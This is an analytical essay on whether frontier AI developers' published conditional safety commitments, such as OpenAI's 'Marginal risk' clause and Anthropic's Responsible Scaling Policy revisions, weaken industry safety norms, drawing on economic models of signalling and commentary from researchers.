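# Does announcing conditional restraint weaken AI safety norms?

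## What the conditional clauses say

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish policies promising safeguards against the gravest harms their models could do. Some of these policies include conditional restraint, which means holding back, or promising to, on terms that depend on rivals. A developer may write that it could loosen its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without any, or that it will accept some burdensome restraint once its competitors have accepted it too. People who want AI built carefully disagree about whether announcing such terms weakens the norms that would otherwise hold developers back. Critics think a public condition leads everyone to expect the promise to lapse and turns what ought to be a duty into a bargain. Defenders think an open condition is more honest than a promise the company would break under pressure,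 and that it may give rivals a reason not to relax first.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. It consists mostly of if-then promises. For instance, if tests suggest that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must add filters against such requests before release. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who stole them could run the model without the filters.

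Anthropic (2023) published the first of these frameworks, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, on 19 September 2023. Its original text credits the underlying design to the researcher Paul Christiano and the testing group ARC Evals. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. By early 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted something similar, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these documents, and some developers must now publish one by law, though developers still write their own frameworks and can change them.

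### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

OpenAI added its clause in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. The framework tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research) and sets two thresholds in each. A model with "High" capability would amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability would create unprecedented ways of causing it. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It promises adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

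A short section headed "Marginal risk" then deals with a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's reasoning is that such a system would raise the risk to the whole world and so limit how much good its own precautions could do. In that event it "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires in the same capability area, subject to four qualifications:

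- it must rigorously confirm that the rival has really done this;
- it must acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- it must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm;
- it must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back that up.

The accompanying post, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), shortens the last of these to keeping safeguards "at a level more protective" and leaves out the comparison. The omission matters because the comparison is with the rival's safeguards, so the required level of protection depends on them. If a competitor released a model that could coach novices through making a known pathogen, with no filters at all, almost any filter would be more protective. The clause therefore sets no floor, meaning a level of safeguards, fixed in advance, that a developer promises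 to keep whatever rivals do. The assessment of overall risk is a stronger constraint, but it probably weakens in the same circumstances, because the worse the rival's release, the less OpenAI's own relaxation would add to the existing danger.

The clause is narrow in other ways. It takes effect only after a fact about a rival's system is confirmed, so a rumour or a forecast would not be enough. Relaxing in cybersecurity would not permit relaxing in biology. The clause uses the word "could", so OpenAI is free to do nothing. In a separate document on legal compliance published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

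### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's history is more complicated, since the condition began in a footnote and later shaped the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the 2023 original as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeats the sentence. Read plainly, it means that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards were not ready, regardless of what anyone else was doing.

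There were exceptions, however, which Williams and Freund quote. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help with the defence. The second version's exception was much broader and did not require a bad actor. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. This exception predates OpenAI's clause by six months and resembles it closely. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were already conditional in principle.

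Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic declines to commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It cites a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but anyone who held back alone would lose out. If one developer paused while others pressed on, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this had not yet happened.

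When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave more practical reasons. Its tests for dangerous capabilities had proved too ambiguous to persuade outsiders that a model had crossed a threshold. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards also looked unachievable for any single company. The research institute RAND, for example, had described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

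In the rewrite, Anthropic dropped the public-commitment sentence and the promise to pause that it implied. It kept the safeguards already in operation, which it calls ASL-3 protections: filters on dangerous requests, controls on who gets exemptions from those filters, and security against theft. It promises to maintain or improve these protections whatever rivals do. Williams and Freund therefore judge that Anthropic weakened its promises about future safeguards but not about those already in place.

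Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, lists version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, as current (Anthropic, 2026). Appendix A of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out the terms about rivals, pairing three scenarios with three commitments.

*Anthropic in the lead.* If Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has one, unless it comes to believe that it no longer has a significant lead.

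*Competitors have strong safety measures.* This clause applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, again delaying if necessary.

In the *general upleveling* scenario, one competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

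Much depends on the definition of "highly capable". A model qualifies if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research, and there are two ways to reach that threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, and progress compounds. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, that is a ninefold gain, and a year at double pace would bring nine times nine, or an 81-fold gain. Anthropic reworked this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

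On 5 November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR said it was plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already passed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved leaned the other way (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). On 9 November Anthropic wrote, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, judging by what it expected of future models and by its overall rate of progress (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The commitments in Appendix A apply to highly capable *models*, so it is unclear whether a finding about the company's overall progress brings any of them into effect.

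Anthropic also reserves the right to be more careful than the appendix requires, and says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the scenarios do not cover. It did something similar at the end of November, when it held back a model because its safeguards were not ready, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral.

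### Relaxing and joining

These terms fall into two main types. In a relaxation clause, a developer now under restraint states that it may loosen its safeguards if a rival operates without comparable ones. OpenAI's clause is one, and so were Anthropic's exceptions of 2023 and 2024. In a joining clause, a developer states that it will accept a restraint once rivals accept it too. "Competitors have strong safety measures" is the clearest example. "General upleveling" is a weaker one. A single rival can trigger it, but it never obliges Anthropic to wait.

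Under "Anthropic in the lead", the restraint lasts while rivals are behind and may end when one catches up, however careful that rival is, so the clause fits neither description. If all the developers at the front are careful, the joining clause applies instead. If any of them is not, the appendix does not require Anthropic to delay.

Version 3.4 also has a procedure that comes close to relaxation, though it loosens no particular safeguard. Anthropic may go ahead with a model even when the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, if it argues that its own models add relatively little to the risk from other companies' models. It must then publish an analysis of its competitors and say how much the comparison influenced the decision. If the comparison played a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. OpenAI's reasoning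 under "Marginal risk" is much the same.

A developer can often express the same intention as either type of clause. A company that would keep strict safeguards if its rivals did, but not otherwise, could announce "we keep strict safeguards, but may relax if our rivals have none" or "we will adopt strict safeguards once our rivals have them". As long as it knows what its rivals are doing, it can end up with the same safeguards under either announcement.

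| What the developer knows about its rivals | Under a relaxation clause | Under a joining clause |
|---|---|---|
| They have strict safeguards | Stays strict | Becomes strict |
| They lack them | May relax | Need not tighten |
| It cannot tell | Stays strict | Need not tighten |

The two policies differ in the bottom row, which is probably the usual situation. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to determine whether a scenario applies. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival is careless before it may relax, so a lack of information favours restraint. Anthropic doesn't have to tighten until it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful, so the same lack of information favours freedom. Williams and Freund make the same point about Anthropic's own history, noting that the company used to start with a high level of safeguards and lower them if others fell short, and now starts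 with a lower level and raises it if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Starting points also matter when several developers write the same type of clause. If two companies both start with strict safeguards and have relaxation clauses, neither gives the other a reason to relax. If they instead start with weaker safeguards and have joining clauses, each can wait indefinitely for the other, even though both would prefer that everyone had strict safeguards.

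The table exaggerates the contrast in one respect, because Anthropic's lower starting point is well above nothing. Its joining clause determines only the difference between its own plans and its recommendations for the industry. At the automated-research threshold, for example, it plans ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. For the industry it recommends a much more demanding standard, a strong argument that using or stealing the models would not make even a team backed by a leading state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

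A single rival without safeguards is enough to trigger OpenAI's clause. If that rival is a frontier developer, it is also enough to keep Anthropic's main joining clause from taking effect, because that clause requires evidence about all frontier developers.

### Norms, and the question at issue

Even if two clauses can lead to the same conduct, what a company announces may affect what other people expect. A social norm is a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and think others expect them to. In a queue, for example, someone who comes to believe that the rest of the line is about to push forward may push too, without having changed their mind about queueing. A professional norm is a standard that members of an occupation hold themselves to as part of doing the job properly. An engineer following such a norm would refuse to certify an unsafe bridge whether or not another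 firm would certify it. Publicly making restraint conditional is fairly compatible with a social norm, which already depends on what others do, but much less compatible with a professional norm. People disagree about which of the two AI safety more closely resembles.

Defection means dropping a restraint that others are keeping, or that people expect them to keep. On its face, a relaxation clause covers how a developer responds to somebody else's defection. But if one rival out of five abandons its safeguards and OpenAI relaxes in reply, OpenAI has also dropped a restraint that the other four still keep, and those four may find it hard to tell its response from a defection.

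Arguments about these clauses often conflate three questions. The first is whether a developer should hold back even when its rivals won't, which Anthropic answers with its collective-action argument. The second is how to word a condition, including what triggers it, who has to prove what, and whether there is a minimum level of restraint. The third, which is the question here, is whether a developer that would relax its restraint or refuse to go first under certain circumstances should say so in advance. Someone could accept Anthropic's reasoning about pausing alone and still think it a mistake to publish the conclusion, or reject the reasoning and still prefer that a company which believes it say so.

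The documents do little to isolate the effect of announcing a condition. Anthropic's condition was public from 2023, but only in a footnote, and Williams and Freund report that many readers still took the promise to pause as binding. Version 3.0 stated the condition prominently, but on the same day it also reversed the starting point and withdrew commitments on future security. Anyone who attributes later events to the announcement would first have to rule out those two changes.

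## The case that stated conditions weaken the norm

A developer that would loosen its safeguards if a rival did so could keep that intention private. The objection to publishing it is that the announcement itself does damage, because other people act on what they learn from it. Readers may conclude that the developer expects others to defect. They may come to see restraint as an exchange, in which a rival's lapse ends the duty. Engineers may also stop seeing it as their job to refuse to release a dangerous system regardless of what competitors do.

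Critics of the AI companies have said fairly directly that such clauses signal that the companies expect defection, and they have made part of the argument about trade. None of the critics discussed below makes the full argument about professional norms. That argument and the explanation of why one company's pessimism would spread to others are reconstructions from theory.

### Bad news about rivals

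People rarely write terms for events they consider impossible, so when OpenAI published its relaxation clause, readers could infer that it thought a careless release by a rival was likely enough to plan for. OpenAI's opinion of its rivals carries some weight because it competes with them for staff and follows their work closely. A rival might then expect less restraint from the rest of the industry. An employee whose manager asks for a delay might wonder who else is delaying, and a regulator might decide that companies won't keep to voluntary frameworks. Readers also learn that OpenAI might relax its own safeguards, which gives them another reason to expect less restraint across the industry.

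Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions to the clause for the magazine Fortune. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, came closest to the signalling argument. He said the company was showing that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone", that competitive pressure really governed its decisions, and that the line about rivals was a sign of a coming race to the bottom. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The rest of his statement was a general criticism of companies for racing to build uncontrollable AI despite admitting the risks, and he didn't say how this clause would make the race worse.

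OpenAI acknowledges the danger in the clause, where it promises to stay more protective than the careless rival "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the clause in full.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made a more explicit prediction about version 3 of Anthropic's policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (1 April 2026), he said the change would "weaken the willingness of others to incur costs" and embolden people who want to press on regardless. "Endorsing race logic and the impossibility of cooperation has its consequences," he wrote. He still thinks a company whose commitment depends on others should say so, and most of his post is about a promise he considers broken. Williams and Freund have a milder version of the same worry. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and if Anthropic now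 calls its earlier promises unrealistic, the others may use that as an excuse to weaken theirs without adding the new public reporting that Anthropic offered in exchange.

### How pessimism could spread

None of these critics explains why learning that one company is pessimistic would change what another does. Economists have studied a similar puzzle in employment, where incentive pay or closer monitoring sometimes makes people work less. Sliwka (2007), in *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm*, attributes this to what a contract reveals about the beliefs of the person who wrote it.

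In his model an employer either trusts a worker, for example by paying a fixed wage, or controls the worker with incentives or a minimum level of effort. Some workers are always selfish, and some are always fair, meaning that they care to some extent about the employer's payoff. The rest are conformists, who behave fairly only if they believe that fair workers outnumber selfish ones. The employer has dealt with many workers and knows which type is more common, but the individual worker doesn't. A conformist who receives a controlling contract therefore infers that selfish workers are more common and becomes selfish too. If the employer offers trust instead, the conformist infers that fair workers are more common and behaves fairly.

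This inference is reasonable only if pessimistic employers wouldn't also offer trust. Suppose, using invented figures, that an employer earns 8 from a fair worker under trust and 9 under control, and 0 from a selfish worker under trust and 4 under control. The employer then earns more under control from either kind of worker. But if trust makes a conformist fair and control makes the same person selfish, the employer earns 8 from that person under trust and 4 under control. An employer who knows that three quarters of the settled workers are fair does better by trusting once conformists make up about 30% of the workforce. An employer who knows that only a quarter are fair needs about 45%. Between those two shares, only the optimist trusts, so a worker can tell from the contract which kind of employer offered it. With fewer conformists, neither employer trusts, and with more, the pessimist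 trusts too, in order to pass for an optimist.

In the AI case, a developer that publishes a relaxation clause resembles the controlling employer, and some of the other developers are the conformists. The comparison is imperfect because Sliwka's employer is better informed than the worker, whereas a rival knows its own plans better than OpenAI does. The rival may still learn something about other rivals from the clause, and regulators and junior staff could learn more. Sliwka also expects the effect to be weaker where people can watch each other work. Outsiders can test a released model's filters fairly easily but can't see how well a company guards its weights, so bad news about rivals should weaken security more than filters.

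Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, also consider reputation. In their model, a person does the right thing if three benefits together outweigh the sacrifice: the person's own concern for others, any material reward or avoided penalty, and the gain in other people's esteem. Esteem depends on how common the behaviour is. When nearly everyone complies, the few who don't comply look unusually bad, and this stigma leads most people to comply.

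When a lawmaker knows more than the public about how people behave, the law can reveal some of that knowledge. A heavy penalty suggests that many people would otherwise misbehave, which makes misbehaviour less shameful. To support a strong norm, the lawmaker may therefore choose a lighter penalty than the offence would otherwise call for, implying that only disreputable people need a penalty. Bénabou and Tirole also find that strong incentives in one area can worsen behaviour in other areas where no incentives apply, by convincing people that "society is rotten".

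By the same reasoning, a leading developer makes defection less shameful when it treats a rival's defection as an ordinary contingency. A company thinking of dropping its safeguards can expect less outrage if the industry's policies already plan for that. The effect could spread to work that no framework covers, such as warning competitors about a near miss.

Two results in *Laws and Norms* complicate this application. First, a heavier penalty in the model still increases compliance overall, because its direct effect is always larger than the effect of the bad news. A relaxation clause fines no one, so nothing offsets the bad news unless the clause deters rivals in some other way, as its defenders argue it does. The second result favours the clauses. If the lawmaker's private knowledge concerns how much harm an act does rather than how many people commit it, a tougher law *strengthens* people's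 motivation. OpenAI's clause also conveys information about harm, because it describes a rival's unprotected release as something that could significantly increase the risk to the world. Its effect depends partly on whether readers are more struck by how dangerous the release would be or by how likely OpenAI seems to think it is.

### Restraint as one side of a trade

The argument about trade would apply even if readers learned nothing new about rivals. In an ordinary contract, a serious breach by one side usually frees the other. A company that presents its safeguards as given in exchange for its rivals' safeguards invites people to reason about safety in the same way. A rival's lapse then makes restraint harder to sustain and also appears to remove the obligation altogether.

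Making safeguards conditional on a rival's conduct is odd, because the people the safeguards protect have no part in the dealings between the companies. If one company raises the public's risk of an engineered epidemic, the public has not given a second company permission to raise it further. The assessment of overall risk that OpenAI requires only partly answers this objection, because it probably constrains OpenAI least when the rival's release is most dangerous.

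The condition also changes what people inside the company argue about before a release. Besides whether their own safeguards are good enough, they can argue about whether a competitor's are comparable, and a team under pressure to launch has a reason to conclude that they aren't. With joining clauses, the same pressure gives the team a reason to find the evidence about rivals insufficient. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, doubts that companies tend to act on the ambiguous evidence about rivals that a conditional pause requires.

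Mowshowitz fears that companies will use their competitors' behavior as a "basically universal excuse to go forward" however risky that is, at least when holding back requires sacrifice. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had said that if all its competitors were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, Anthropic was committed to doing as well or better. Mowshowitz replied that the danger doesn't depend on how a company compares with its rivals, and that being as responsible as the least responsible major rival would reassure nobody, although he expected Anthropic to do much better than that in practice. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the more general point that a commitment exists so that others can rely on it "when the environment is not favourable".

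These critics describe a weaker obligation. Thinking of safety as a trade might also weaken the motive itself, so that people care less about safeguards even while their rivals keep to the terms. Psychologists and economists use the term motivational crowding out for cases where attaching a price, penalty or contract term to an act weakens a moral or intrinsic motive for doing it. None of the critics claims that this happens, and the two economic models give the idea little support. The conformists in Sliwka's model lose a moral motive, but only because they learn something about other people. Experiments on crowding out are better evidence on whether the terms of a deal can have this effect by themselves.

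### The professional norm

If AI engineers held to a professional norm against releasing dangerous systems, news about competitors would not affect their decisions. A published condition makes that news relevant. An employee who might once have said "we don't do that here" now has to show that the condition hasn't been met, or that the proposed adjustment goes too far. Managers, lawyers and the sales department may have views on both questions. New employees learn from the policy that careful people in this profession relax when others do. All of this can happen even if no rival does anything and the condition is never met.

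Anthropic originally wanted its policy to build something like this norm. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the post announcing the rewrite, Anthropic says it had hoped the policy would be "an internal forcing function" that made staff treat important safeguards as requirements for training and launching models. It had also hoped to start a "race to the top" in which other companies would introduce similar policies.

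A policy also affects who joins a company and who stays. Sliwka extends his model to this case and finds that control can strengthen the norm among the remaining workers if it mainly repels selfish ones, but that the employer does better to trust if control repels enough fair ones. Anthropic's old promises seem to have attracted people who cared about safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that the company had used these promises in recruitment, and Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, answered that they "definitely played some role", though a smaller one than talk of not pushing the frontier of AI. If an unconditional promise draws people with a strong sense of duty, a conditional one may draw fewer of them, though nobody appears to have measured this.

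Thomas comes closest in this debate to the argument about professional norms, in a remark that Mowshowitz endorses. He thinks virtue ethics, which judges an act by the character it expresses, offers a reasonably strong case against imposing a real risk of extinction on the planet. That case gives a company a reason to hold back regardless of what its rivals do, but it doesn't show that publishing a condition makes engineers less conscientious. Thomas himself considers version 3 a substantial improvement on the earlier policies.

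### A worked example

A simple rule shows how these effects could combine. Suppose a developer restrains itself if

v + s·q ≥ c

where v is the duty it feels regardless of others, q is the share of its rivals that it expects to restrain themselves, s is the weight it gives to that share, and c is the cost of holding back. The numbers below are invented, with s and c both fixed at 4.

| Situation | v | q | v + s·q | Does restraint hold? |
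|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 2 | 0.6 | 4.4 | Yes |
| The developer expects less of its rivals | 2 | 0.45 | 3.8 | No |
| Its sense of duty also falls | 1.5 | 0.45 | 3.3 | No |
| Expectations recover, but duty doesn't | 1.5 | 0.6 | 3.9 | No |

Bad news about rivals lowers q. In the second row, that is enough to end the developer's restraint, even though the developer cares about safety as much as before and would give up no more by holding back. Once it stops holding back, other developers that were counting on it have to lower their own estimates of q, which can lead them to stop too.

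If the announcement also erodes the professional norm, v falls too, and the loss becomes harder to reverse. When v is 2, the developer holds back if it expects at least half of its rivals to do so. When v is 1.5, it must expect at least 62.5% of them to hold back, so restoring expectations to their old level of 60% would no longer be enough.

Moving some of the motive from v to s represents turning a duty into a trade, because that part then counts only to the extent that rivals restrain themselves. If v falls from 2 to 1 and s rises from 4 to 5, the total is still 6 when every rival is careful, and nobody would notice a difference. At q = 0.6, however, the shift lowers the total from 4.4 to exactly 4, and restraint has no margin left.

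### What the objection must assume

The example works because the developer starts close to the point where restraint fails. A developer with v at 4.5 would hold back even if it expected every rival to defect, while one with v at zero would hold back only if it expected every rival to do the same. An announcement can only change what a developer does if its v is between those values.

Bénabou and Tirole dispute the rule's further assumption that pressure to hold back always increases with the number of others doing so. In their model, pressure is weakest somewhere in the middle, when compliance and noncompliance are both common. Stigma is strong when almost everyone complies, but when hardly anyone does, the few who comply gain great honour, which grows as their number falls. If restraint at the frontier is already rare, news that even fewer companies will hold back could therefore make restraint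 more attractive.

The argument also depends on readers taking the clause as a forecast that rivals will be reckless. People who insure their houses don't generally expect a fire, and a developer that is fairly confident in its rivals might still want a clause for the unlikely case that one of them proves reckless. In Sliwka's model, the worker learns from the contract only because optimistic and pessimistic employers write different ones. If cautious lawyers would put the clause into any company's policy, readers can infer very little from it about what a company expects.

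An announcement can erode a professional norm only if the norm exists, and in AI it may be weak. Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the US Department of Homeland Security, compared the industry with aviation in an interview for *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures," he said.

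Most importantly, an announcement weakens the norm only if the audience had expected something better. If the developer in the example had already put q at 0.45, its restraint would have failed before any announcement. If it had put q at 0.3, a clause like OpenAI's might even have reassured it, because OpenAI would have to confirm a rival's lapse and publicly admit any adjustment before relaxing its own restraint.

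A joining clause can be good news in the same way. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within a few hours on 12 September 2026. Huamani and Chan point out that the industry's proposals depended on mutual collaboration and, to some extent, on regulation. Even with these conditions, anyone who had assumed that the companies would not slow down on any terms had reason to expect more restraint from them afterwards.

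Before version 3, people's expectations of Anthropic varied widely. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Mowshowitz also quotes a 2023 exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Version 3 could disappoint people who believed these assurances, but others never had. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, wrote that he had not had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy, and another commenter called its weakening "priced in". Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

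Bad news also came from sources other than the announcement. At the time of the rewrite, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. By September, according to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026), few people really trusted the industry or the safety advocates who had come from inside it.

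Saying nothing might not have preserved much trust. Bénabou and Tirole consider a policymaker who can reveal or withhold evidence about how well people behave. Such a policymaker publishes good news and hides bad news, so a sophisticated audience treats silence as a bad sign. A developer that left its conditions out of a safety framework could meet the same suspicion, particularly from rivals that face similar pressures and can guess what they would do in its place. However, rivals' expectations matter most to the argument about bad news, and the published reactions to version 3 come mainly from researchers, commentators and Anthropic's own staff.

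## The case for stating conditions openly

A company that means to relax its safeguards if a rival does will probably relax them whether or not it has told anyone. Defenders of published conditions therefore think it should say so. Employees and regulators could then plan for what the company will do, and a rival might hesitate to relax first if it knew what would follow. Honesty with employees and regulators could be worthwhile even if it deterred no rival.

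### Escape clauses

The idea of publishing an exit from a safety commitment is about as old as the frameworks themselves. METR (then ARC Evals) published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in 2023, a week after Anthropic's first policy. METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones would "move forward as fast as they can", which might be more dangerous than if nobody had adopted a policy.

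It therefore suggested that a developer reserve the right to keep building more capable systems if it believed that the risk from other companies' work was unacceptably high. Before using this right, the developer would have to try everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, itself included, and tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using this right and that its own work was no longer safe.

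Few executives would want to make that last admission, so METR's clause would be hard to use as a routine excuse. OpenAI's 2025 clause is easier to use. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge an adjustment, but it must also have concluded that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Its announcement would therefore tend to reassure people rather than alarm them, as METR's was meant to do.

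Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, explained the reasoning for a wider audience in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He thinks nobody is likely to enforce safety rules on every developer, and that enforcing them on only some could put the responsible ones at a disadvantage in a high-stakes race. To reduce this problem, he proposes including "escape clauses" in early, voluntary commitments. In his sample wording, a developer may stop following its commitments if someone who doesn't follow them is close to building more capable models.

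That sentence is much looser than METR's version, to which Karnofsky refers readers for detail. Under his wording, the developer need only show that the other company's model may soon be better, not that it is dangerous. Karnofsky hoped the situation was not imminent, because the companies likely to build the next generation of models had mostly shown interest in such commitments. He also saw the clauses as a stopgap. He wrote that in the long run nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from "racing toward large commercial opportunities", and that governments would have to regulate.

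Another of his points is a reason to exclude security from an escape clause, even if competitive pressure can justify relaxing filters. A reckless group can catch up by stealing a careful developer's model and running it with few precautions. A careful developer that responds to a reckless rival by loosening the security around its weights makes that theft easier.

### Promises that mislead

The honesty argument for stating conditions openly is that people rely on a company's promises when they make decisions. A researcher may join a company because it has promised to stop if its models become too dangerous. A legislator may put off a bill because the leading companies already seem to have bound themselves. If the company would in fact carry on under pressure, knowing that might have changed both decisions. The researcher could have worked elsewhere and the legislator could have made the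 promise compulsory, but by the time the company breaks its word, it may be too late to do either.

In the previous section's worked example, a developer held back while it expected 60% of its rivals to do the same, and stopped holding back when bad news lowered that figure to 45%. A defender of open conditions can reply that if 45% was the right figure all along, the announcement only corrected a mistake. Critics can reasonably answer that expecting restraint can help bring it about, so a hopeful estimate that everyone shares may turn out to be accurate, in which case nobody has been deceived. But this answer applies only to promises that depend on rivals keeping theirs. If a company would give in to its investors even while every rival held back, other people's confidence would not make it more likely to keep its promise.

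In February 2026 Anthropic gave a version of the honesty argument for separating what it would do alone from what it recommends for everyone. Its earlier policy had left the strictest safeguards largely undefined, because it was hard to specify protections for models several generations away. The company had also recognised that it might be unable to put some of them in place alone. It had hoped to coordinate with governments by the time its models needed them, but governments moved slowly. Anthropic could still have kept its promise in name by defining the safeguards to be easy to meet. It thought this "would undermine the intended spirit" of the policy, and said it preferred to acknowledge the difficulty before its models needed those safeguards.

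Under the new arrangement, Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it issues a risk report, which must address any gap between its own measures and its recommendations for the industry. Under the old policy, admitting such a gap could have meant that it had to stop. Now it can report the gap, and readers can see how far the company falls short of what it thinks the industry needs.

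Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in 2025 and pressed for the rewrite, thinks the old promise was also distorting the company's assessment of risk. If concluding that a model is dangerous would force a company to pause for years, its staff are under pressure to conclude that it isn't. He accepts that the rewrite may show regulators that companies won't take the most demanding measures alone, but he believes this is true and sees little value in hiding it.

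The main weakness of this defence is that a promise can strengthen the intention behind it. Anthropic credits its original policy with pushing it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, because it had to meet its own standard. The prospect of embarrassment presumably helped hold the company to that standard. If a company replaces a demanding promise with an accurate forecast of what it would do without one, it loses some of that pressure, and the forecast becomes more likely to come true. Anthropic's side replies that goals work best when people can reach them, and that some of the later safeguards were out of reach.

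The honesty argument supports stating a condition prominently on the day a company makes a promise. It gives less support to making the condition prominent two and a half years later, after people have chosen jobs and formed opinions based on the promise. Disclosure at that point is better for them than a later surprise, but it doesn't undo their reliance on the promise.

### Experiments on hypocrisy

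Defenders can cite psychology research to argue that people mind deception more than inconsistency. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) reports five studies of how people judge someone who condemns an act and also commits it. In the first, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, 619 participants read about an athlete taking banned drugs, a student cheating in an exam, an employee missing a deadline and a member of a hiking club having an affair. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only when they didn't know how the character behaved. They apparently took the condemnation as a sign of good conduct.

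Condemning an act was a stronger sign of good behaviour than claiming outright to behave well, and participants judged people more harshly when that sign was false. In a story about illegal music downloads, they thought worse of a downloader who condemned the practice than of one who falsely denied doing it. But they judged "honest hypocrites", who condemned an act and admitted that they sometimes committed it, no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet about it. Admitting to a different but equally serious offence did not soften their judgement in this way, so an admission seems to help only when it corrects the false impression created by the condemnation.

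By this reasoning, a developer that promises unconditional restraint while expecting to break the promise gains an unearned reputation for caution. Stating the condition corrects that impression. However, an honest hypocrite still calls the act wrong. A company using METR's wording would be in roughly that position, because it would have to call its own conduct unsafe. A company that presents relaxing its restraint as a reasonable response to a careless rival is instead claiming that the act is sometimes acceptable.

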